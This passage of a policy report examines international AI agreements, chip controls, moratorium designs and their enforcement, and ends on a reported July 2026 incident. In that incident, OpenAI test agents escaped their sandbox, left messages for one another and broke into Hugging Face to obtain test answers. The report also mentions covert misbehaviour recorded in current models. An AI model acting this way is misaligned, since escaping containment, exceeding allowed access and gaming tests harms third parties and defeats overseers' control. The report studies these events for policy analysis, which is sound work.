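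The AI Office is also small for the job. In the spring, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports them (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Even with a right of access, Europe faces the same shortage of experts and reliable tests as the United States.

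### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe may also join the treaty (Euronews). Members of the treaty must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, and must assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

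The United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it in September 2024, under President Biden. It has not ratified the convention, so the treaty does not bind it. Ratification looks unlikely under Trump, who opposes international control of AI.

Even full American membership in the convention would do little about frontier models. The convention mainly covers governments and companies that act on their behalf. Each country may decide how to address the rest of the private sector, an option that American negotiators wanted. The convention excludes national defense and does not require countries to apply it to national security work. It also exempts most research on systems not yet in use. It creates no inspectors or fines, and members enforce it mainly by reviewing one another's progress at a conference.

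### How could the United States join a binding agreement?

The president has to negotiate an international agreement, so Congress cannot conclude one by itself. There are three main routes:

| Route | Approval needed | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention | A minority of senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, usually after 60 senators vote to end debate | US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement | The House must agree as well |
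| Executive agreement | The president alone | US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 | It cannot go beyond powers the president already has |

In the new Senate, a treaty would need about 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it, as many as overriding a veto would. An agreement that both houses approve would need about four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate. Congress sometimes waives the 60-vote requirement for trade agreements by promising them a quick vote, but it would have to pass a law to do that for AI.

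An executive agreement is the fastest route. A president could use one to share test results with allies or warn other governments about incidents. But the president could not use it to make developers hire auditors or seek approval for new models unless a statute already allowed this. A later president could usually withdraw from it just as easily.

Treaties often need a further law to take effect domestically. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties are not enforceable as domestic law until Congress passes legislation. The process can take years. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate consented in April 1997, and Congress did not pass the law that let international inspectors into American chemical plants until October 1998.

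Agreement can come much faster on a well-defined problem. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987. The US Senate approved it six months later, and it took effect in January 1989. The negotiators had a list of chemicals whose production each country could count in tons, and manufacturers were already developing substitutes. Governments have no comparable measure of danger for frontier AI and no agreed way to check what a laboratory is training.

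### Washington's refusal and the companies' appeal

Trump ruled out all three routes for now in a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*). He also compared warnings about AI to predictions of climate disaster and said he would encourage the technology instead of restricting it. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China had joined them.

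The next day, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring models' abilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels between governments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Both said their companies would slow down if safety required it.

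Both companies have an interest in common rules, which would also bind their competitors. They also risk little by asking for international rules while the president opposes them. Still, a biological weapons ban has a useful precedent in Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which requires every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. The council can make decisions that bind all UN members, so a similar resolution on AI would not need ratification by all 193 members. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

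The American objection is partly about who should regulate. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the council that governments should build their own expertise and institutions and cooperate by sharing good practices (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). National regulators can respond to their own voters and revise their rules without asking dozens of other governments. But Kratsios's approach would not help a country whose computers were attacked by a model that another country had failed to regulate.

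### Promises without penalties

Other governments have continued without a binding agreement. On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron brought leaders and companies together to announce the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States was not among the first signers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the main commitments:

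- Governments and developers will create a common framework for testing models, building on the international measurement network to which NIST's center belongs.
- They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and a shared public database.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models, and have a way to shut them down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

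The shared database could be the most useful of these, because it would let governments compare tests and notice when a developer's results differed from everyone else's. But the French announcement included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI*, 2026). Macron has since suggested that companies should have to accept the call's principles to access markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Governments could require this through national law, which would make the voluntary declaration much more like the AI Act.

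The UN's proposal is at an earlier stage. On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He wanted countries to use common terms, make their safety assessments comparable and share lessons from serious incidents (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)), but he did not ask for one set of rules.

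The UN has places to hold those talks. In 2025 it set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every country, and a panel of 40 scientists (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). Neither can regulate a company. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so persuading governments to meet his deadline will fall to his successor.

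### A coalition of allies

The United States could also work with a smaller group of countries that have AI expertise, compatible laws or control over important technology. Britain, Japan and several others already have government bodies that test models. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister endorsed closer exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting, while noting that countries could oversee models in different ways.

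#### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a test from an approved laboratory in another country instead of repeating it. NIST and its Canadian partner already run a joint certification program for encryption products. American, British and European officials could agree on how to test an AI model's hacking ability and who is qualified to run the test. Each government would still decide how to respond to the result.

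Multinational rules could let regulators share test results, which would save developers from repeating similar tests and give each regulator more evidence than it could produce alone. The testers would have to agree on details such as the token budget, since a laboratory that allows more tokens could rate the same model as far more capable. They would also need permission to exchange sensitive results.

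Trust between regulators can take years to build. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognize each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not work as planned. They revised it in 2017, and it did not cover human medicines from every EU country until 2019. AI officials could move faster by starting with a few tests, as AISI and CAISI did when they examined Kimi K3 together.

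Congress could give such cooperation legal force without a treaty. An AI statute might let a developer meet part of its audit requirement with an approved foreign evaluation, much as California allows a designated federal document to replace its incident reporting rules. But companies could then seek out the most lenient laboratory in the coalition, so the statute would need to let American officials inspect foreign laboratories or reject their results.

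#### Controlling the supply of chips

Export controls on chips are already binding. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia in the United States designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines that print the most advanced designs. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands added their own equipment controls in 2023. American rules also cover some foreign companies' products that rely on US technology.

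These controls need no consent from China and no new treaty. They can slow a rival developer, but they do not require any developer to test its models or to prevent its agents from escaping. They also lose much of their effect once a company has trained a model and published its weights. Developers can get around them through smugglers or overseas data centers.

A government could offer chips in return for safety commitments. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that tied some countries' access to security conditions and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Allies may hesitate to give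 up their own sales if an American president can relax the controls in a trade deal.

### Delay, weak terms and China

Opponents of multinational rules often say they take too long, and the AI Act supports that complaint. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Lawmakers added those rules after the original proposal, as chatbots became popular. A later amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027. But acting alone is not necessarily faster, since Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in the same period.

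Large agreements also tend to settle on what the least willing member will accept. The Council of Europe's convention gained American support partly by letting countries decide how to treat private companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an update. A smaller coalition can set stricter terms, but developers outside it can ignore them.

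China is the most important country that might stay outside a multinational agreement. In February 2025, it and 57 others signed a declaration on open and ethical AI at a Paris summit, while the United States and Britain declined (The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025)). In September 2026, its UN ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. These statements are weak evidence that China would accept binding limits, because neither required it to open a laboratory to foreign inspectors.

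If China stayed out, allied rules would still cover most leading developers. Coalition members could also restrict commercial use of Chinese models that had not passed an agreed test. The Montreal Protocol similarly limited trade with countries that did not join. Such limits would work less well for AI, because customs officers can stop chemical shipments but not private downloads. Opponents also fear that China would overtake countries that restrained their own companies.

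If China joined, the rules would cover the developers of the strongest open-weight models, but negotiators would probably have to accept weaker terms or find a way to check compliance that neither side regarded as spying. A narrower agreement may be easier to reach. Before Trump met Xi Jinping on September 24, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972 to prevent collisions and misunderstandings between their navies. A president could agree to such a system without Senate approval, and neither country would have to let inspectors into its laboratories or stop training a model.

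## What would a moratorium on AI development stop, and could it be enforced?

A moratorium would make at least some companies stop training models, whereas the notification system that American and Chinese officials discussed in September would let them all continue. Its effect would depend on which work the law halted, for how long, and whether inspectors could tell that the work had stopped.

### The 2023 pause letter

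In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on shared safety rules. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak.

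After the March 2023 open letter called for a pause, no leading developer announced one and no government imposed one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but the company kept adding to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk announced a competitor, xAI. Politicians paid more attention to AI risk that year, though the popularity of ChatGPT would probably have had much the same effect without the letter.

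Even a willing company would have struggled to comply. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so a competitor could not tell which of its own planned models would be "more powerful," and no agency was responsible for checking. Some people who shared the signers' worries thought the letter asked for too little. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

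### Four choices in every moratorium

Anyone who drafts a moratorium has to decide what triggers it, what it covers, how long it lasts and what ends it.

A moratorium can begin when a law takes effect, or later, when a test shows that a model has some dangerous ability. Waiting for a test result spares companies a halt that may prove unnecessary, but the test has to detect the danger in time. Lawmakers can define what the moratorium covers by computing power, model capabilities, or physical equipment such as data centers.

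A fixed-term moratorium ends unless people who want it to continue persuade the government to renew it, whereas an open-ended one lasts until people who want to resume work show that they have met the end condition. A finished task, such as a published rule, is a fairly clear condition. A judgment that the technology is now safe is much harder to apply, because experts will disagree about it.

Recent proposals differ on all four choices. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a later statement from the Future of Life Institute, which seeks a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez instead proposed a bill to limit equipment by halting the construction of new data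 centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) calls this a "reasonable pause" in AI development. Companies could still train models in existing data centers, so the bill would slow development more than stop it.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it covers | Length | What ends it |
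|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Agreement among developers, or government action | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No specific test |
| 2025 statement | A ban | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | Broad scientific consensus on safety |
| Data center bill, March 2026 | Enactment | Construction of new data centers | Open-ended | An AI safety law |
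| Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Enactment | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Open-ended | A staffed department with clear rules |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would ban one class of AI permanently and pause work on a much larger class. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in Britain also have a bill against superintelligence.

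#### The permanent ban

Sanders's bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). It defines superintelligence as AI that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

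The bill's wording narrowed before its introduction. An earlier summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. The sponsors' later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" people across "most" domains. A model that equaled people at programming, mathematics and office work might have met the earlier definition but would not meet the later one.

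The later definition is still hard to apply because it doesn't specify whether to compare AI with an average person or an expert, and the result also depends on which tasks are chosen. Courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a developer facing prison would have a serious argument that this one is too vague.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Evaluators have already recorded covert misbehavior in current models. If any deception counted, the ban could cover products already on sale, so the law or the new department would have to set a threshold for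 deception.

#### The pause and what follows it

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure the EU AI Act uses. Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would stop new models of roughly the scale the 2023 letter treated as the limit, although developers have since learned to build much better models with the same amount of computing. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential for medicine.

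Once the pause ended, companies would have to deal with a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence at every stage:

1. A company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department.
2. It would submit a plan before it began to develop a model.
3. The department would inspect the model and decide whether to approve it for public deployment.
4. Officials would monitor the model afterward and could order the company to modify it, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

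This proposal would require approval before release, with further controls before and after. The department would have scientific advisers but would face the same shortage of reliable tests as any other AI agency.

Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and individuals outside companies could face up to 20 years in prison for certain reckless violations. Companies could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit assets, including intellectual property. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

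The threat would be frightening, but the government might hesitate to carry it out against a company whose software hospitals and banks rely on. Prosecutors grew more cautious about destroying large firms after 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following a conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. Smaller penalties that officials were more willing to use might deter companies better.

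The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and wants stronger regulation, said the sponsors deserved credit but that he preferred a "more measured approach." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Sanders believes voters want much more aggressive policy, even if this bill fails.

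### A pause that lasts until a department is ready

Stan reports that the pause would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, so its length would depend on how fast the government can set up the department. Four earlier agencies, including the CFPB and the Department of Homeland Security, took about seven to 19 months to issue their first major rule. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and the new department took as long, it would issue its first major rule between February 2028 and February 2029.

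The staffing condition could take longer to meet. The sponsors' announcement describes a department that is "up and running," which is easier to achieve than full staffing. Large agencies almost always have vacancies, so a strict reading could extend the pause for years after the rules were finished. Congress could avoid this by naming the posts that must be filled and setting an end date for the pause that applies unless lawmakers extend it.

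This design also changes who gains from a slow start. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would escape some duties until the new office issued its rules. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the same developer could not train its next model during the delay, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for the department's budget and the quick confirmation of its secretary. Opponents of AI development would have the opposite incentive, and a minority of senators might be able to prolong the pause by holding up the department's funding.

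A president who disliked the pause could try to end it early by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article, raises a broader concern about political control, because a single department would decide which advanced systems may proceed. It also cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak as a reason to doubt federal competence, but concedes that they do not prove an AI regulator would fail. The concern about political control has better support, since officials removed Fable from the market in June 2026 without publishing their evidence. A department that issued charters would have far more ways to favor or punish a company.

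### What would inspectors have to observe?

To enforce a pause, the government would have to keep track of chips, data centers, training runs and companies' internal use of their models.

Advanced chips are the easiest place to start enforcing a moratorium because so few companies make them. Congress could require sellers to register each chip and owners to report each transfer. But companies already own millions of these chips, and a register that began in 2027 would miss any that their owners chose not to declare.

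Large data centers are hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 advanced chips, with its cooling, draws roughly 15 to 20 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 American homes, so the local power company knows about it. But finding a data center does little to show whether a company is violating a moratorium, because the company can use the same chips to train a model or to answer customers' questions, and it could lawfully answer questions during a pause.

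#### Telling training from ordinary use

A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^25 operations in less than 12 days. An inspector who visited twice a year could easily miss the whole training run, so inspectors would need records of how the chips had been used.

Large training runs are recognizable partly because they use thousands of chips that work on one model and exchange data almost constantly. A copy of a model that serves customers needs far fewer chips. Reinforcement learning is making this difference less clear. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it according to which attempts succeed, so much of the computing consists of the model producing answers, just as it does for customers.

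In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and test whether the snapshots fit the developer's declared training history.

Sampling can work well when a hidden run is large. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a company secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. The chance that a random sample of 300 chips includes none of those is:

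(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

Inspectors would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding the run. If the company used only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 to have the same chance. The calculation assumes that every chip is registered and that the company cannot falsify its records. Secure logging of this kind would probably require changes to the chips or their software, so it would not be ready when a pause began.

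Internal use is the hardest to detect because nothing is released to the public. A company could use an unreleased model to write code or help design its successor while telling the government that it had stopped. The bill would have the department monitor frontier systems at every stage, but doing so would require continuous access to company networks or employees willing to report what they see.

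*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead an international halt and verify it by tracking chips and how companies use them. The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, because limits on chips alone would not be enough. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

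#### Small runs and better algorithms

A fixed computing threshold gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year pause, a model that takes 10^25 operations at the start would need far fewer by the end:

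10^25 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^24

A thousand chips could perform that many operations in about two weeks, in a run well below the legal threshold. The estimate is uncertain. A pause would slow this progress because researchers test some ideas only in large runs, but they develop many others in small experiments that the pause would allow.

Companies can also get better results from models they have already trained, for instance by giving them larger token budgets, which greatly improved hacking results in AISI's tests. A pause on training would not prevent this, and it would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

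Congress could respond by lowering the threshold over time, which would extend the moratorium to universities and small companies with harmless projects. Or it could forbid dangerous abilities regardless of computing power, as the bill's precursor provisions seem meant to do. Officials would then depend on tests, which can miss an ability if testers do not draw it out. A ban on certain research would cover better algorithms more directly, but if it stopped scientists from publishing their methods, it would invite a First Amendment challenge.

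### How earlier moratoria turned out

#### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, including some that would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The request was voluntary, and no researcher is widely known to have defied it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded.

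Berg's group had several advantages over the signers of the 2023 letter. It named specific experiments, so scientists knew what to postpone, and it planned a meeting to decide how to continue. Few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public grants. The companies that would later sell products based on the technique barely existed, so almost nobody lost money by waiting.

#### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

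In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. Officials commissioned a study of the risks and consulted a board of scientific advisers. NIH resumed funding in December 2017, once the government had a new procedure for reviewing such projects.

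The halt lasted 38 months, although it initially affected only about 20 projects and NIH later let about half of them continue. Like the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, it had no deadline and was to last until the government finished a policy. The government could easily enforce the halt because it controlled the funding, but the halt did not bind scientists with private or foreign money. Leading AI developers mostly use private money, so Congress could not stop them by withholding funds. The new policy did not end the dispute, and President Trump ordered another halt to federally funded research of this kind in May 2025.

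#### Offshore drilling, 2010

The drilling moratorium affected a large private industry, so it is a better guide to how AI companies might react. In May 2010, after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill, the Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling that stopped work on 33 rigs.

Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the order. He found that the department had not explained why the failure of one rig made every other deepwater rig an immediate danger. On July 12 the department issued a new order, with more evidence, that covered rigs based on their equipment instead of water depth. It lifted that order on October 12, but took until the end of February 2011 to approve a new well of the kind it had halted. The companies had to meet new safety rules, and the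 department was reorganizing the agency that issued permits.

An AI pause could last longer than its legal end date. Even after the Department of Artificial Intelligence finished its rules, developers would need charters and approved plans before they could resume training.

The Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary decisions applies to agencies, not statutes, so the ruling against the drilling order would not directly threaten the Sanders-Casar bill. A company challenging the bill's pause would have to argue that it violated the Constitution, for instance by taking the company's property without compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The new department's decisions, such as refusing a charter, would face the kind of review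 that defeated the first drilling order. A president who tried to impose a general pause without new legislation would need clear authority under an existing statute.

### The main arguments

#### Would China take the lead?

The most common objection is that a pause in the United States would let China catch up. Trump has told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Casar has acknowledged, Roll Call reports, that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

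The timing makes this a serious objection. If American companies stopped and Chinese developers kept improving at the same pace, the Chinese developers would take six to eight months to close the gap that CAISI measured. A new department would probably need most of that time to issue its first rules, and might need more than twice as long.

Supporters of a pause reply that Chinese companies would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much, because they get some of their progress from American work by training on the answers of American models and adopting published methods. Supporters also argue that if developers cannot control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains nothing. The second argument is strong against a race to superintelligence but weaker for models that are merely useful in war or espionage, where a lead of a few months could matter.

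A joint halt would avoid the problem if each side could verify it. Under the bill, the new department and the State Department would pursue a ban abroad, and Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, and the halt held until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. Other countries could detect most large nuclear explosions from far away, but a secret training run gives no such signal. An AI agreement would therefore need more intrusive inspections.

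#### Would the work move abroad?

Some AI development would move abroad under a US moratorium. In July 2010, during the federal moratorium on deepwater drilling, Diamond Offshore sent two rigs from the Gulf of Mexico to Egypt and the Republic of the Congo, though most of the affected rigs stayed. AI developers can move more easily in one respect, because they can rent computing power overseas without shipping equipment.

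Congress could reduce the loss by applying the pause to American companies wherever they train models and by using export controls, which the bill's sponsors favor, to keep advanced chips from countries without similar rules. Neither measure would stop engineers from taking jobs with foreign developers. The longer a pause lasted, the more people would have a reason to leave, and if it were open-ended, they would not know how long they had to wait.

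#### Would companies catch up afterward?

Another objection is that developers would quickly make up lost time. During a pause they could stockpile chips, collect data and test new methods in small runs. When it ended, they could immediately train a much larger model. If developers soon recovered half the ground lost in a 12-month pause, the lasting delay would be six months, and abilities would improve faster than usual just after the pause. Testers would have fewer intermediate models to learn from, so dangerous abilities might surprise them.

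How far companies could jump ahead after a pause depends on whether chips keep accumulating during it. If investors expected a long pause, they might build fewer data centers, and a limit on construction like the one in the March bill would reduce the stockpile further. Lawmakers could also lift the pause in steps, for example by doubling the permitted computing power every few months. The Sanders-Casar bill would let the department control the restart through charters and approvals. Companies would have had the most opportunity to jump ahead after a fixed-term pause with no limits afterward, which the 2023 letter's minimum request might have produced.

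#### What would people lose?

A pause would delay the benefits of new models, including medical research and software that finds security flaws before criminals do. People could keep using existing products, but the loss would grow as those products fell further behind what companies could have built.

Supporters answer that the delay is worth it if the danger is large enough. Suppose a year's pause delayed new medicines that would have saved 100,000 lives, and that an AI catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The pause would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by more than:

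100,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

A poorly designed pause could fail that test by raising the probability, for example by moving development to less careful companies. Nobody can currently measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in either direction, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about whether to pause.

#### Would safety research use the time well?

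The argument for more time is strongest where researchers already know what is missing. Current tests work poorly for agents, for models that recognize an evaluation, and for measuring how much a model helps a would-be attacker. Researchers could work on all three problems with existing models.

Opponents reply that some dangers appear only in more capable models, so safety researchers need access to new ones. An exception for safety experiments would help, but it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary development as safety work. The department would have to examine each request, as NIH did when it exempted gain-of-function projects.

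A pause alone would not produce the research. If CAISI's budget stayed as small as it is now, it could do little extra testing in a year. During both biological moratoria, particular people were responsible for holding a conference, completing a risk study or writing rules. The 2023 letter suggested work for the six months but gave nobody the money or the responsibility to do it.

### Voluntary slowdowns in 2026

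In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he favored trying to slow down if other countries did the same. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office published to announce the bill, quotes pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development in some circumstances. According to MeriTalk, the office complained that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to act on those pledges.

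Anthropic took such a step on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, while its smaller-scale research continues.

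In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A six-week pause at one company can have little effect because its competitors keep working. Suppose Anthropic would have built the first model with some dangerous ability on March 1, and another company would have built one on March 4. If only Anthropic waits 42 days, the ability still appears on March 4, three days late. If both companies wait 42 days, it appears on April 12. The joint pause would delay the ability by less than 42 days if the companies continued their smaller experiments and used what they learned to improve the next training run.

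A single company's delay may still be worthwhile. Anthropic can use the six weeks to protect its model against theft, and its decision gives competitors a public example to follow. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in persuading competitors to slow down, because it falls behind them if it waits alone.

The companies could try to agree on a joint delay, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A shared promise not to train new models could break that law even if the companies' motive was safety. Congress could exempt a supervised agreement with a much shorter statute than the Sanders-Casar bill and without creating a new department. The agreement would also need a way to check that the companies had stopped, since each would gain by continuing in secret.

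## How would each option handle the same incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. No government agency caught the agents, and no law clearly required OpenAI to report the incident. The options differ most in whether they would have changed either fact.

### What happened, and who responded

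OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public on July 9, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it never meant to release. To see the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. The test environment gave the agents no direct internet access, but they found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

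The agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Hugging Face contained the attack itself. It announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it and said it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the test. On July 20 it concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public on July 21.

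OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test and let continue. On July 5 the company found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It shut the service down, made some fixes and resumed hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

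OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behavior. Officials mostly sought information. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, partly because OpenAI seemed to have missed the attack while it was happening. In late August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, which showed that a state can use its general powers to compel a company to produce documents even when no AI law applies.

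### Why existing law did not clearly require a report

Of the three state laws, only California's frontier AI law was in force in July. At an August 10 hearing, an official from the state's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

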